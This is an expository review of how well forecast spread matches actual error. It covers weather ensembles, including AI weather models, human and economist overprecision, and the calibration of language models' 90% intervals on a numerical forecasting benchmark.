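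Another test is to plot squared error against ensemble variance. With a very large, perfect ensemble, the fitted line has a slope of 1. But the variance of a small ensemble is a noisy estimate of the true variance, so some low spreads occur by chance. If the true variance changes from day to day with a standard deviation of 60% of its mean, and the distributions are normal, the expected slope is only 0.54 with 10 members and 0.87 with 50, after correcting for noise in the ensemble mean. When a 10-member ensemble has an unusually low spread, the true uncertainty is therefore usually higher than the spread suggests.

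*Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) tested this explanation on forecasts several weeks ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over about 85% of the area, the slopes didn't differ significantly from what ensemble size alone would produce. The remaining 15% is more than the 5% expected by chance, but neighbouring places share weather, so they aren't independent tests.

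### How a faulty ensemble can pass both tests

A ratio of 1 and a flat rank histogram are necessary but not sufficient for a reliable ensemble. Hamill's forecaster showed that opposite errors can cancel in a histogram. *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) shows that this can also happen when every forecast has the same simple fault.

They drop the assumption that the truth behaves like a member and repeat the calculation. Three differences between the members and the truth now matter:

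- mean bias: the members' long-run mean minus the truth's
- variance bias: the members' long-run variance minus the truth's
- covariance bias: the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth

The expected gap between spread and error is then

((n + 1)/n) × average ensemble variance − mean squared error = −(mean bias)² + variance bias − 2 × covariance bias

The gap is zero in a reliable ensemble because all three biases are zero, but it is also zero whenever the three terms cancel.

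Their first experiment combines a mean bias with extra variance so that the ensemble's spread matches its error. The rank histogram still has a slope and a hump, so an analyst who uses both tests will notice the problem. A method called the Reliability Budget removes the mean bias from the calculation, which also shows that the ensemble is too wide.

In the second experiment, Dirkson and Buehner simulated 100,000 forecasts with 50 members each. The members had no mean bias, but they deviated twice as far from the long-run average as the real weather did. Neither the Reliability Budget nor the rank histogram detects this fault. The variance bias was exactly twice the covariance bias, so their effects cancelled.

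Suppose real temperatures have a standard deviation of 5°C around normal, and each ensemble member's temperatures have a standard deviation of 10°C. The average ensemble spread and the typical error of the ensemble mean are both 4.2°C. But when the ensemble mean is 10°C above normal, the real temperature is usually within about 1°C of 5.4°C above normal, so it falls among the members closest to normal.

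The ensemble exaggerates every departure from normal, and its spread is just large enough to cover the resulting errors on average. Its 90% intervals almost always contain the actual temperature when the ensemble mean is within 12.5°C of normal, but almost never do when it is more than 17.5°C away. A forecaster who knew about the exaggeration could move each ensemble mean about halfway back to normal and state a standard deviation of 0.75°C instead of 4.2°C.

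In the third experiment, the members instead vary too little, so on unusual days the truth falls among the most extreme members, but the ensemble again passes both tests. Dirkson and Buehner then tried a wide range of variance and correlation errors. The ratio, the rank histogram and the part of the CRPS that measures calibration all looked right along a curve of combinations, only one of which was reliable.

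Two other checks reveal these faults. One compares forecast probabilities with observed frequencies for particular events. In the second experiment, the forecast probabilities of very high temperatures were much too high. The other is the earlier variance check, which the second experiment's forecasts failed because the variance of outcomes was 25 degrees squared, while the average stated variance and the variance of the centres added up to about 100.

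### An operational example

To see whether this happens outside simulations, Dirkson and Buehner examined Canada's 20-member global ensemble. They used five-day forecasts of temperature at a pressure of 925 hPa, several hundred metres above sea level, over North America from 12 July to 12 September. They treated an analysis as the truth. An analysis is a best estimate of the state of the atmosphere that combines observations with a short forecast.

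In a large part of the southeastern United States, the forecast temperatures varied much more than the real ones. The variance bias was about twice the covariance bias, so the spread nearly matched the error once the mean bias was removed. The rank histogram was then also roughly flat. But the ensemble gave too high a probability to temperatures in the top 5% of their usual range, and on unusual days the analysis often fell among the least extreme members.

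This shows that the cancellation can occur in a working forecast system, but not how common it is, because two summer months contain only a few independent spells of weather. The variance and covariance biases also tended to have the same sign in other regions, at other heights and for other variables, which makes cancellation more likely.

### When widening an ensemble is the wrong correction

Forecasting centres often adjust their ensembles until the spread matches the forecast error. If the spread is too small, they widen it, for example by adding random noise to each member. Dirkson and Buehner warn that this can leave the underlying fault in place or make it worse.

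In their example, the members' departures from normal are again twice as large as the real weather's, but each member has a correlation of 0.9 with both the other members and the truth. The spread is smaller than the error and the rank histogram is U-shaped, so the ensemble looks too narrow. The right correction is to halve every member's departure from normal, which also halves the spread. The table compares this correction with adding noise, for real temperatures with a standard deviation of 5°C.

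| | Original | Noise added | Departures halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 3.2°C | 5.0°C | 1.6°C |
| Typical error of the ensemble mean | 5.0°C | 5.0°C | 1.6°C |
| Spread-error ratio | 0.64 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected CRPS | 2.9°C | 2.8°C | 0.9°C |
| Average probability of temperatures in the true top 5% | 21% | 22% | 5% |

Adding noise makes the ensemble pass both tests but leaves the error unchanged. It also increases the variance bias and lowers each member's correlation with the truth from 0.90 to 0.84, so the forecast is worse by Dirkson and Buehner's measures. The expected CRPS improves slightly, because a forecaster who can't correct a wrong centre does best to widen the spread. The main harm is that forecasters who see a ratio of 1 may not look for the correction that would cut the error by two-thirds.

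Dirkson and Buehner find that an ensemble whose spread is larger than its error should generally be narrower. When the spread is smaller than the error, the ensemble should always be widened if the members' long-run variance is correct, or if that variance is too small and the members agree with one another more than with the truth. In other cases, the right correction may be to narrow the ensemble further.

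They propose replacing the single comparison with three statistics, calculated separately for each place and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks):

- the mean bias
- the variance bias
- the predictability bias, which is the correlation between two members minus the correlation between a member and the truth

A reliable ensemble has zero for all three, and errors in one can't cancel errors in another. For normal distributions, an ensemble with zero for all three is also reliable. For quantities such as rainfall, which aren't normally distributed, an ensemble could have the right means, variances and correlations but a distribution of the wrong shape.

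### Spread in recent AI weather models

*FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI model from Nvidia on forecasts for 2020 and compared a 50-member ensemble with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The spread-error ratio was near 1 for most variables. The ensemble was slightly too wide at first and too narrow at lead times of about 24 to 200 hours, after which the ratio gradually approached 1. The rank histograms followed the same pattern and showed a slight bias in temperature.

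Bonev and colleagues suggest that the ensemble was too narrow in the middle period because every member started from the same weather. They also found that GenCast was mostly too wide by this ratio. The earlier study of conformal correction, which included GenCast, mostly found intervals that covered too few outcomes. Both results can be right because the ratio gives more weight to places with large errors, while coverage weights every place equally.

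FourCastNet 3 also passes a partial check for variance bias. The variations across its weather maps were within about 20% of the strength of those in ERA5 at every scale, from continents to small storms. This check measures variation across a map rather than over time at one place, so it doesn't replace Dirkson and Buehner's statistic.

In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (August 2026), Almeida, Otero and colleagues added an ensemble to Aardvark Weather, an AI model that forecasts directly from raw observations. They added learned noise to the part of the model that estimates the current weather from the observations, and randomly switched off some connections in the part that steps that estimate forward in time. Combining seven versions of each part gave 49 ensemble members.

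The table shows the ratio averaged over six variables, and the coverage it would imply for normal forecasts without bias.

| | Spread-error ratio | Implied coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of current weather | 0.60 | 68% |
| Day 1 | 1.03 | 91% |
| Day 5 | 0.95 | 88% |
| Day 10 | 0.93 | 87% |

Averaged over days 1 to 10, the ratio ranged from 0.92 for temperature near the ground to 0.97 for north–south wind and sea-level pressure. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had a ratio of 1.24 on day 1 and just above 1 later. On day 1, then, the AI ensemble's spread was closer to its typical error. But ECMWF's forecasts were far better overall. The AI ensemble's CRPS was 71% worse on day 1 and still 9% to 17% worse by day 10.

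At weather stations, the AI ensemble's ratio was lower, at 0.84 to 0.93 for temperature and 0.80 to 0.97 for wind speed. Almeida and colleagues point out that the part of the model that converts maps into station forecasts adds no uncertainty of its own. Errors in the station measurements can also lower the ratio by adding to the apparent forecast error. Dirkson and Buehner allow for this by subtracting the variance of the measurement errors from the mean squared error.

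In another test, Almeida and colleagues withheld data from an infrared satellite instrument, the most influential source of observations. The variance from the noise in the first part of the model rose by between 66% and 84% on days 1 to 4, as it should when the model has less information. But that noise accounted for only 13% of the total variance on day 1 and 4% on day 10, so the total changed by no more than 4% in either direction. An ensemble's spread can be right on average and still change very little when the model loses an important source of information.

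*HRRRCast* (Abdi, Jankov and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower ratio for an AI model of weather over the United States, averaging about 0.6 across selected variables. The ensemble was clearly too narrow. Its size would not explain this, since adjusting for 10 members would raise the ratio only to 0.63.

HRRRCast's members differ only in the random noise from which the model generates each forecast. Abdi and colleagues plan to also vary the initial weather, to represent uncertainty about the starting conditions, and to add noise during each step of generation, to represent uncertainty about the model.

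### Why models trained on residuals come out too narrow

Low spread can also come from the training data. Kim, Dean and Soma (2026), in *Mind the Residual Gap*, studied AI models that turn coarse weather maps into detailed ones. In a common design, one network predicts the average detailed map, and a second learns to generate the residuals, the differences between real maps and that prediction. Adding different generated residuals to the same prediction gives an ensemble.

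The first network fits its training examples more closely than it fits new ones, so the training residuals are too small. Even if the second network reproduces them perfectly, the ensemble will be too narrow for new maps. The same problem occurs in ordinary regression. If a shop fits 10 coefficients to 50 weeks of sales, the average squared residual is 0.8 times the true noise variance, but the average squared error for new sales under the same conditions is 1.2 times that variance. If the shop sets the spread from the residuals, the ratio of spread to error is √(0.8/1.2) ≈ 0.82, and the 90% intervals cover about 82% of new outcomes.

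The gap was far larger for the weather maps. Kim and colleagues used maps of winds high above the northeastern United States, with the coarse maps from ERA5 and the detailed ones from a separate American system. The average squared residual was 0.55 in training and 4.29 in testing. If the training residuals average zero for any given coarse map and the second network copies them exactly, the expected ratio is √(0.55/4.29) ≈ 0.36. The measured ratio for CorrDiff, a standard model of this kind, was 0.32.

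The gap comes partly from overfitting and partly from systematic differences between the two weather systems. In a separate test on simulated fluid flows, Kim and colleagues distorted the coarse inputs by increasing amounts. As the distortion grew, the standard model's errors increased and its spread-error ratio fell.

A correction called ReMatch holds out some data from the first network's training and measures the residuals on it. It then adjusts the training residuals to resemble these more realistic ones before training the second network. For the wind maps, this raised the average squared residual in training from 0.55 to 2.19.

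| Method | Spread-error ratio | Root mean squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrDiff | 0.32 | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| ReMatch, same type of first network | 0.63 | 1.81 | 1.16 |
| ReMatch, stronger first network | 0.72 | 1.72 | 1.10 |
| CorrDiff with an added uncertainty estimate | 0.87 | 1.86 | 1.15 |

ReMatch roughly doubled the ratio of spread to error without increasing the error, but the ensembles remained too narrow. We'd expect this, because the corrected squared residuals in training were still only about half as large as those in testing. Giving the second network an uncertainty estimate produced a ratio closer to 1 and about the same CRPS as ReMatch with the same type of first network, although the error was slightly larger.

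This explanation doesn't apply directly to HRRRCast, which has no separate network to predict the average. Where it does apply, the correction depends on setting aside enough data that resemble the conditions the model will face. In the fluid-flow tests, the ratio could fall substantially when Kim and colleagues set aside very little data.

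## How wide people's forecasts are

People often forecast with distributions or intervals that are too narrow for their actual accuracy, which psychologists call overprecision. Overprecision is different from optimism, which is an error in the centre of the forecast. An economist can be pessimistic about next year's growth and still be far too sure of the figure.

In the standard experiment, people give 90% intervals for facts they only partly know, such as the year of Mozart's birth. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (2023) that as few as half of these intervals contain the right answer. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, only 30% to 35% did on average, whichever of several estimation techniques people used. If the errors are normal and unbiased, 50% coverage means the standard deviation is about 40% of what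 it should be, and 33% coverage means it is about a quarter.

A trivia question, such as the year Mozart was born, has one fixed answer, so uncertainty about it comes from ignorance and not from chance. To separate the two, Soll and colleagues asked about people and places with measured variation, such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia. Chance enters because commuting times vary among workers, and the US Census Bureau has measured how much. Someone who doesn't know the census figures is also uncertain about the distribution itself, and should therefore state a wider distribution than the real one.

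People may make their forecasts too narrow because they think the world varies less than it does, or that they know the distribution better than they do. They may also recognise their ignorance but not widen their forecasts to allow for it.

### A Gini coefficient for forecasts

The people in these experiments gave probabilities for bins, some of them open-ended, so calculating a standard deviation would have required guessing how the probability was spread within each bin. Soll and colleagues instead used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it measures how unequally a person divides probability among the bins.

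To calculate the coefficient, sort the bins from most to least likely and add up the probability in the top bin, the top two, and so on, stopping before the last bin is added. The coefficient is twice the average of these running totals, minus 1. It is 0 if every bin has the same probability and 1 if one bin has all of it.

In their worked example, a hypothetical person guesses the finishing time of a random runner in the 2016 Boston Marathon.

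| Finishing time | Stated probability | Running total | Actual share of runners | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 hours | 38% | 38% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 4 to 5 hours | 25% | 63% | 28.7% | 36.5% |
| Over 6 hours | 20% | 83% | 0.4% | 36.9% |
| 3 to 4 hours | 12% | 95% | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| Under 3 hours | 5% | 100% | 5.5% | 100% |

The stated running totals average 70%, which gives a concentration of 0.395. The actual shares, sorted by size, give 0.689, so this person's distribution is less concentrated than the real one. But the person ranked the bins badly. Adding up the actual shares in the person's order gives −0.121, the concentration this ranking would justify. The stated running totals are 26 percentage points too high on average.

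Like entropy, the coefficient ignores how far apart the bins are, so it can't be converted into a standard deviation.

### Spread that ignores ignorance

In the first experiment, 594 people recruited online each answered five questions about commuting times, education, home prices, incomes and temperatures in large American cities. About half learned the median of each distribution, such as the median household income in Cleveland.

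| Average concentration | Without the median | With the median |
|---|---|---|
| Stated distributions | 0.437 | 0.433 |
| Real distributions | 0.403 | 0.406 |
| What good calibration required | 0.212 | 0.266 |

Overall, the stated distributions had a concentration of 0.435 and the real ones 0.404, while good calibration would have required 0.238. People's running totals were therefore about 10 percentage points too high. Knowing the median reduced people's overprecision by making them more accurate, but it barely changed their spread.

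Soll and colleagues preregistered four predictions, recording them before collecting the data. The predictions that people would be overprecise, and more so when they knew less, both held. The other two failed. One was that stated distributions would be less concentrated than the real ones, as Moore, Carter and Yang had found in 2015 with balls falling through rows of pegs. The other was that people who knew the median would state narrower distributions.

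The second experiment made the change in knowledge more obvious. Its 672 participants answered two rounds of three questions. Some were told the most common category in both rounds, some in neither, and some in only one. People didn't widen their distributions after losing this help or narrow them after gaining it, although Soll and colleagues had expected both. Without the help, stated concentration exceeded the calibrated level by 0.230 in the first round and 0.220 in the second. With it, the gaps were smaller, at 0.159 and 0.132, again because people became more accurate.

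In the third experiment, 960 people who had passed a short maths quiz considered only the most common of five categories. One group estimated the share of workers, in Atlanta for example, who fell in the most common category of commuting time, whichever it was. The other group chose the category they thought was most common, then gave the chance that a random worker was in it. The second group's answers should be lower on average, because the category they chose might not be the most common one.

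| | Average answer | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the most common category | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Chance of being in the chosen category | 41.0% | 28.0% |

The two groups gave almost the same answer, so the first was nearly right and the second was 13 points too high. Asking people how confident they were about the category made no difference on average, but their answers showed that they weren't simply forgetting what they didn't know. Those "not at all confident" of the category gave a chance 14 points below the other group's estimate of the share, and they were right to go lower. Those "extremely confident" gave a chance 15 points above it, which can't be right, since even perfect knowledge would only make the two equal.

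Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them. In the shop example, the standard deviation is 3 from chance and 4 from ignorance. Averaging gives 3.5, while adding the variances gives a total standard deviation of 5. If ignorance has a standard deviation of only 1, the correct total is 3.2, but averaging gives 2, which is less than the 3 from chance alone.

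Across the three experiments, people's stated spread roughly matched the real variation due to chance, on average across topics, and added almost nothing for their own ignorance. A different choice of topics might have changed that average. In the first experiment, people made incomes far too concentrated (about 0.41 against an actual 0.28) and temperatures not concentrated enough (0.52 against 0.60). The evidence that spread hardly responds to knowledge is stronger, because Soll and colleagues changed what people knew and the spread barely changed. However, the participants were members of the public earning small bonuses, and they might have done better with practice.

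### Economists at different horizons

Professional economists have that practice. *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty* (Clements, 2012) compares the standard deviations that economists stated in the American Survey of Professional Forecasters with their actual errors. It uses forecasts of annual growth and inflation for 1983 to 2010. In the table, "eight quarters ahead" means early in the year before the target year, and "one quarter ahead" means late in the target year. The errors are root mean squared errors of individual economists' point forecasts, averaged across economists, in percentage points.

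| Quarters ahead | Growth: stated standard deviation | Growth: error | Inflation: stated standard deviation | Inflation: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.01 | 1.79 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.63 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.29 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Economists were overconfident when forecasting growth two years ahead and underconfident about both variables by the end of the target year. Their errors in forecasting growth fell by a factor of six over this period, while their stated standard deviations only halved.

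Clements suggests that economists overlook the carry-over effect. Annual growth is the change in average output from one year to the next, so it is approximately a weighted sum of seven quarterly growth rates, with weights of ¼, ½, ¾, 1, ¾, ½ and ¼. The first quarter of the target year has the largest weight, because growth in that quarter raises output for the whole year. By the last survey of the year, only the final quarter, with a weight of ¼, is still unknown.

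If quarterly growth rates are independent and equally variable, the standard deviation of the forecast is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the quarters still unknown. That square root is √(44/16) ≈ 1.66 with all seven quarters unknown and 0.25 with one left, so the standard deviation should fall to 15% of its starting value. The standard deviation the economists stated fell too little, to 46% of its starting value for growth and 57% for inflation. Clements and colleagues later confirmed that individual economists' stated variances generally fall as the target date approaches.

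The survey's bins may explain some of this. When bins are one percentage point wide, a forecaster who expects a value on the boundary between two bins has to split the probability between them, however certain they are. Clements fits a triangle to forecasts that use only one or two bins, which gives a standard deviation of 0.41 for this split. But the same method gives 0.20 when all the probability is in one bin, so the bins alone wouldn't make narrow forecasts average 0.48.

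### Which centre the spread belongs to

The underconfidence also depends on whether an economist's intervals are centered on the mean of their stated distribution or on their point forecast. The two often differ, and the point forecast tends to be more accurate. Clements calculated coverage both ways, using the same stated spread.

| Outcomes inside the interval | 50% interval around the distribution's mean | 50% interval around the point forecast | 90% interval around the distribution's mean | 90% interval around the point forecast |
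|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 8 quarters ahead | 28% | 31% | 60% | 61% |
| Growth, 1 quarter ahead | 53% | 78% | 81% | 95% |
| Inflation, 8 quarters ahead | 37% | 37% | 72% | 71% |
| Inflation, 1 quarter ahead | 53% | 90% | 86% | 96% |

One quarter ahead, the distributions that economists stated were close to calibrated, though slightly overconfident in the tails. They look much too wide only when centred on the published point forecasts, which were more accurate than the distributions' own centres. Anyone who combines the published point forecast with the stated spread will therefore overestimate the uncertainty.

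Two years ahead, the choice of centre hardly matters and the distributions are too narrow either way.

### How firm the finding of overconfidence is

Liberty Street Economics found the same pattern in the American survey for 1982 to 2022. For forecasts one to two years ahead, squared errors averaged two to four times the stated variance. Typical errors were therefore 1.4 to 2 times the stated standard deviation. With normal forecasts, 90% intervals would then cover only 59% to 76% of outcomes. For forecasts less than four quarters ahead, squared errors were smaller than the stated variance.

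These estimates are imprecise. For growth, the overconfidence was statistically clear only at seven and eight quarters ahead, and for inflation it wasn't clear at any horizon. Its size at long horizons also depends on which years are included and, as noted earlier, on how a curve is fitted to the bins. When Clements left out surveys from 2007 onwards, the error of the consensus growth forecast eight quarters ahead fell from 1.61 to 1.26, while the average stated standard deviation stayed at about 1.0. Much of the apparent overconfidence therefore came from one recession, and we can't tell from one event whether economists should have allowed for it.

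Campbell and Moore's *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* gives a much harsher estimate. They examined 16,559 forecasts from the survey, which began in 1968. Economists were on average 53% confident but were right 23% of the time, The Irish Times reported in *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). Even when 100% confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time. Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) reports that Campbell and Moore found little sign of optimism, so bias doesn't seem to be the cause. They explored one half of the data and checked their results on the other, which guards against chance patterns.

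The 53% is the confidence economists had in the range they thought most likely. If that range were always centred on the mean of a normal forecast, a fall from 53% to 23% would mean the standard deviation was about 2.5 times too small. Clements found less overconfidence. Averaged over all eight horizons, 50% intervals around the distributions' means covered 42% of growth outcomes and 46% of inflation outcomes. The difference may be partly due to the periods studied. Clements starts in 1981 because earlier surveys asked about output without adjusting for inflation, and some didn't ask about the same years.

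Forecasters aren't always underconfident at short horizons either. *Are macroeconomic forecasters optimists or pessimists?* (Huang, Pilbeam and Pouliot, 2022) made a similar comparison using the European Central Bank's survey for 1999 to 2020. Stated uncertainty was lower than actual uncertainty at both short and long horizons, for growth, inflation and unemployment.

The American results fit together best if forecasters adjust their stated spread too little for how much they know. The spread is then too small when they know little and too large when most of the answer is already known. In the experiments on commuting times, new information didn't change the spread at all. In a related pattern that psychologists call the hard-easy effect, people are most overconfident on hard questions. The European results fit this explanation less well, because the spread there was too small even when little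 was left to learn.

Economists may also trust their own information too much. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, separate the effect of public news on forecast revisions from other effects. A forecaster who thinks noisy private information is more precise than it is will move the centre of the forecast too far and state too small a spread.

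### Finance chiefs, epidemiologists and tournament forecasters

In the best-known study of company executives' forecasts, *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of US stock market returns from finance chiefs over ten years. The executives gave a low value, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would fall below it, and a high value, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would exceed it. Only 36% of returns fell within these 80% intervals. If the forecast errors were normally distributed and unbiased, this would mean the executives' standard deviations were about 2.7 times too small.

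The number of forecasts makes this result look more certain than it is, because all the executives were predicting the same index. Ten years contain only ten separate one-year returns, and the period included the 2008 crash. Still, the shortfall is very large. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros et al., 2020), a later study of the same survey, followed executives who answered repeatedly. After a return fell outside their interval, they widened the next one considerably, but not enough to become calibrated.

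Infectious disease experts had a similar problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the experts' 75% intervals, and laypeople did worse, even those who were good with numbers. There were only four outcomes, and deaths and infections were both worse than most experts expected, so the misses amount to little more than one. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, however, experts' predictions were too high, which suggests that the problem is overly narrow intervals rather than a consistent tendency to predict too low.

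People can do much better. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore and Swift (2016) found that forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points. These forecasters predicted events with definite outcomes and could learn from the results over several years. An economist who forecasts growth two years ahead gets far fewer independent results to learn from.

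### Whether a lower spread means a better forecast

Clements found little sign that more confident forecasters are more accurate. Among 23 economists with long enough records, the rank correlation between stated standard deviation and actual error was between −0.28 and 0.30 for growth, depending on the horizon, and never significant at the 5% level. For inflation eight quarters ahead, it was a significant −0.46, meaning that the more confident economists were less accurate. When Clements adjusted for some economists having forecast in harder years than others, that correlation weakened to −0.28, but significant negative ones appeared at five and seven quarters (as strong as −0.51 and −0.49, depending on how errors were measured). No significant correlation linked greater confidence with greater accuracy, although a sample of 23 could miss a modest relationship.

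In the European survey, stated uncertainty hardly predicted the errors of point forecasts, but when Rich and Tracy judged whole distributions, more uncertain forecasters appeared less accurate. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because one of their measures is the average distance between the outcome and a draw from the stated distribution, which grows with the spread. If the shop sells exactly 100 units, the distance is 4 for forecaster A and 16 for forecaster B. If it sells 110, a miss of two standard deviations for A, the distances are 10 and 18, so A still does better. The measure isn't a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster can minimise it by putting all the probability on the median. Their other measure adds up absolute gaps between cumulative probabilities across bins, so it has the same fault. Rich and Tracy note that Kenny and colleagues, using the same survey, found that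 greater uncertainty went with better forecasts.

Forecasters seem to report different standard deviations more out of habit than because some know more than others. Liberty Street Economics found that some American economists kept their standard deviation for next year's growth below 1 percentage point in most years, while others often went above 2. Rich and Tracy found that more uncertain forecasters did not revise their point forecasts more, and for growth they revised their distributions less. If they were more uncertain because they knew less, they should have revised more when news arrived.

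A change in a forecaster's own spread may still be informative. Liberty Street Economics reports that changes in stated uncertainty kept pace with changes in accuracy for forecasts less than a year ahead, but not at longer horizons. If forecaster A usually states a standard deviation of 10 and this month states 5, that probably deserves more attention than the fact that forecaster B always states 20.

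### Asking for an interval or for probabilities

*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes software developers who estimated how long tasks would take. They gave equally wide intervals whether they were asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. For a normal distribution, the 90% interval is 2.4 times as wide as the 50% one. At least some overprecision therefore comes from people offering a range that feels reasonable and paying little attention to the percentage.

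A wide range can also seem unhelpful. Soll and colleagues give the example of being 90% confident that a journey will take between 3 hours and 5 days. Listeners may also reward narrow estimates. In one early study, people found a precise estimate more believable than a wider range that contained it, but when asked which of the two they were more sceptical about, people also chose the precise one.

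People are less overconfident when they judge a range someone else has chosen. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* summarises experiments in which people were strongly overconfident about intervals they produced themselves, but showed little or no overconfidence when they estimated the probability that the true value lay in an interval they were given. One possible explanation, described in *The samplr package*, is that people call to mind a small, fixed number of possible values.

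If someone imagines four values drawn from exactly the right distribution and reports the lowest and highest as a 90% interval, the outcome will fall outside that interval 40% of the time. Small weather ensembles have the same problem. The person would need to imagine 19 values for the range to reach 90%. But if they estimate the probability of a given range from the share of the four values that fall inside it, their estimate will be noisy but right on average.

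Asking for probabilities over a full set of ranges uses this, and Soll and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Haran, Moore and Morewedge in which it produced better-calibrated distributions than asking for a single interval. It reduces overprecision but doesn't remove it. The Survey of Professional Forecasters uses this format. The first two commuting-time experiments did too, and in both, people's distributions were still too narrow.

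Part of the improvement can also be an illusion. If the ranges cover every possibility, the stated probabilities and the true ones both add up to 100%, so people can't be overconfident on average across all the ranges. Their overconfidence shows up only in the ranges they favour. To judge whether a low spread is justified, an analyst has to check those ranges separately, as Campbell and Moore did with the most likely one.

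The width of people's forecasts may depend on what they have seen as well as on how researchers ask. Soll and colleagues cite experiments in which people were less overprecise after watching outcomes occur than after reading a description of them, and less overprecise when forecasting share prices from a past series than when answering general knowledge questions. In both cases people could see how much outcomes varied, but Soll and colleagues expect some overprecision to remain because people couldn't see how much they didn't know.

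## How wide AI models' forecasts are

Language models also give intervals that are too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions based on news reports, such as how large the silver market's supply deficit would be in 2025 (117.6 million ounces). The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, after every model's documented knowledge cutoff.

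Each model made forecasts in three settings: with the question alone, with some background information, and with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles. The table gives coverage with the search tool for eight of the models. The last column shows the factor by which each model's stated spreads were too small, assuming its errors were normal and unbiased.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals | Spread too small by a factor of |
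|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 1.3 |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 1.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 1.9 |

With 1,000 independent questions, a calibrated model's coverage would usually be within 2 percentage points of 90%. These questions all come from the same five months, but they range from sport and court cases to transport and business, so a single surprise that affected many of them is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

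Some of the questions required little forecasting. One published example was how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide each year by 2035, which they had already settled in November 2024. Questions like this should raise coverage, so the models' coverage may have been lower on questions that were still open.

### Wide intervals that still miss

Coverage doesn't measure width, so Qin and Andriushchenko also used the interval score, computed on logarithms. An interval from 90 to 110 scores ln(110/90) = 0.20 if it contains the outcome. If the outcome is 121, which is 10% above the top, a penalty adds 20 × ln 1.1 = 1.9. Multiplying the interval and the outcome by a million wouldn't change the scores, so questions with large answers don't dominate the average.

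GPT-5.1 scored clearly better than GPT-5.4, although its intervals contained about seven fewer outcomes per 1,000. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that GPT-5.1 was better at placing its intervals around plausible outcomes, rather than widening them to make up for uncertainty. Sonnet 4.5 had a poor score and low coverage, which they interpret as a sign that its intervals were wide but still missed outcomes.

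A poor score can also come from outcomes that fall far outside the interval, and the size of these scores suggests this happened. GPT-5.4's average score was 7.32. If its errors were normal on the log scale and its intervals were merely too narrow, that average would require the top of a typical interval to be about 35 times the bottom. Language models don't usually give ranges that wide for everyday quantities. For example, GPT-5.1 gave a range of 4.52 to 4.96 million for Montreal's population in 2027.

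If the top of GPT-5.4's typical interval was instead 1.5 times the bottom, the outcomes it missed would have to be outside the interval by a factor of about four on average. Misses that large look more like the result of wrong units or misread questions than of a slightly low standard deviation. GPT-5.1's better score may therefore come mainly from fewer large errors in its central estimates.

### Whether width follows error

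A useful spread should be larger when the forecast is likely to be further off. Qin and Andriushchenko tested for this by comparing the width of each interval with the error of its midpoint. Wider intervals went with larger errors for every model, but the relationship was much stronger for some models than for others.

They divided both width and error by the true value so that large quantities wouldn't dominate, but this can itself create a trend between the two. Suppose a model always answers "50 to 150". If the outcome is 25, the relative width is 4 and the relative error, measured from the midpoint, is 3. If the outcome is 100, they are 1 and 0. Small outcomes make both figures large even though the interval stays the same.

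The effect can be strong. If outcomes are lognormal with a median at the midpoint of that fixed interval, the correlation between relative width and relative error is 0.38 when the standard deviation of the log outcome is 0.2, and 0.75 when it is 0.5. The upward trend is therefore weak evidence that the models gave wider intervals for harder questions. A fairer test would compare width and error on the log scale, where the width doesn't depend on the outcome.

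How often the models searched gives better evidence, because they could choose whether to look for more articles and presumably did so more often on harder questions. Coverage was about 86% when a model stopped after one round of searching and 65% after five. If the errors were normal and unbiased, the spread would have to be about 1.1 times as large in the first case and 1.8 times as large in the second to give the intended coverage. So even if the models widened their intervals on harder questions, they didn't widen them enough. These figures pool all the models, and some of the fall in coverage could come from weaker models searching more. Still, the pattern resembles people's tendency to be most overconfident on hard questions.

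### Scale, effort and the requested confidence

Coverage fell as the true answers got larger. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several covered less than half. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble judging scale.

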